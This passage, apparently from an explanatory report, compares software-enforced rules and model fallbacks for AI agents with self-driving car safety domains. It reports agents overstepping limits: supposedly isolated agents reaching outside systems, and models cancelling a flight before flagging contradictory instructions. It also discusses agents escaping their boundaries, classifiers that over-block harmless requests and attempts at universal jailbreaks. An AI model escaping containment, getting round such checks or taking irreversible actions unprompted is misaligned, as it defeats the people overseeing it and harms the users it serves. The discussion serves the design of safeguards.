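The alternative is to take some of these decisions away from the model. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined rules that ordinary software can enforce each time an agent tries to use a tool. They describe six types, which they illustrate with an airline's booking agent:

- Before the agent cancels a ticket, the software checks that the ticket belongs to this customer.
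- The software rejects any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer.
- It blocks all other tools until the customer has proved their identity.
- It keeps information about other passengers from reaching the agent.
- It asks the customer to confirm a cancellation itself, without relying on the model to ask.
- After a cancellation, it displays a standard summary in place of the model's own wording.

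Hong and colleagues then reviewed the stated requirements for three agents: the airline agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. Software could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and simple checks were enough for 88 of those. The enforceable share was lowest for medical records, at 34 of 57. A language model had generated the medical-records requirements, so a hospital's own list might give a different figure.

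Software of this sort can't enforce four kinds of requirement: that the agent keep a neutral tone, that it make nothing up, that it collect information from the customer in a set order, and that it follow rules that depend on common sense. The airline's agent, for example, may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to judge what counts as asking. A developer could make this rule enforceable by blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but the agent would then refuse a customer who writes "I want my money back".

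When the requirements were only in the prompt, agents broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model, the agent and whether the user was trying to cause a violation. With the software rules, they broke none, because the software blocks exactly the actions that the researchers counted. The agents still completed no less work. GPT-5's success rate rose from 68% to 70% on airline tasks and from 59% to 72% in the car, although the airline difference could easily be chance. When the software blocks an action, it returns an error message with the reason, and the agent can often find a permitted way to finish.

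The airline's software differs from the cautious agents in *AgentBoundary* because it checks the relevant fact, such as who owns the ticket, rather than how risky the request sounds. It can do this because an airline agent has only a few tools and somebody has worked out the conditions for using each one. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks, 55 of them for general-purpose agents. None of those 55 states checkable rules that apply to everything the agent does.

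Software can still impose coarse limits on a general-purpose agent, such as no internet access, no changes to files or a cap on spending. These limits are easy to check but rule out a lot of legitimate use. An email program could prevent an agent that should only make suggestions from deleting messages, but the same user may want it to delete messages tomorrow. Someone then has to set the permissions again for every task. If a language model sets them based on the user's request, the limits again depend on a model's interpretation.

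Software rules have a further advantage for agents whose goals may be wrong, because they don't depend on why the agent attempts an action. The check on who owns a ticket blocks both a confused agent and one that competently pursues the wrong goal. However, this works only if the agent can't get around the software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an investigation by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, according to which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents reached outside systems in July 2026. A boundary may therefore have to withstand attempts by the agent inside it to get out.

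That is a much stricter requirement than any in driving, where hazards such as fog reach gaps in an operational design domain (ODD) only by chance. It also changes what counts as good evidence. A carmaker might reasonably accept a gap that random inputs would get through once in a million tries, but a capable agent that searches for gaps could find the same one on its first day.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

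A system that detects an out-of-domain request needs a fallback. The simplest is a refusal, but when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to have the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answer certain requests instead. Separate classifiers detect these requests, which relate to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). The user is informed when Opus 4.8 answers, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data.

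The switch isn't automatic everywhere. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, developers who build on Fable 5 have to plan for requests that the classifiers decline, for example by retrying them on another Claude model.

In a self-driving car, the corresponding fallback is a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the shoulder. Both fallbacks take over when conditions leave the permitted domain, and both depend on a detector that can be wrong. But a car stops because it may no longer be competent to drive, whereas Fable 5 hands over to the weaker Opus 4.8 because it may be too capable, with enough skill in biology to help someone design a dangerous virus. Opus 4.8 is a safe fallback only to the extent that it can't give such help, so Anthropic has to assess its abilities too.

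The two fallbacks also differ in how much a false alarm disrupts the user. Anthropic set its classifiers to be cautious and acknowledges that they catch harmless requests. If 4% of sessions trigger a switch and 1 session in 10,000 is malicious, then at most 1 in 400 switched sessions is malicious, even if the classifiers miss none. This false alarm rate is tolerable because users in the other 399 sessions still get an answer from a weaker model. A robotaxi's false alarm ends the trip on the shoulder, and no company could stay in business if that happened on 4% of its trips.

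The restrictions still seriously limit some users. At launch, Fable 5 handed over most requests about biology and chemistry, including those of researchers working on treatments. Anthropic responded by varying the domain with the user, based on a check of who they are rather than a guess about their intentions. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, to approved organizations that defend computer systems, and planned similar access for some biologists.

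The classifiers are learned models, so determined users can try to fool them. An outside bounty program produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that works on almost any forbidden request, in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them take enough time and effort that they can be detected before anyone uses them at scale.

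Switching models works well in a conversation because a single answer usually doesn't commit anyone to anything. An agent halfway through a task may have no safe place to stop. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a traveler wants to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models canceled the flight before flagging the contradiction. Handing the task to a weaker model then would not restore the ticket, so the check has to come before the first action that can't be undone.
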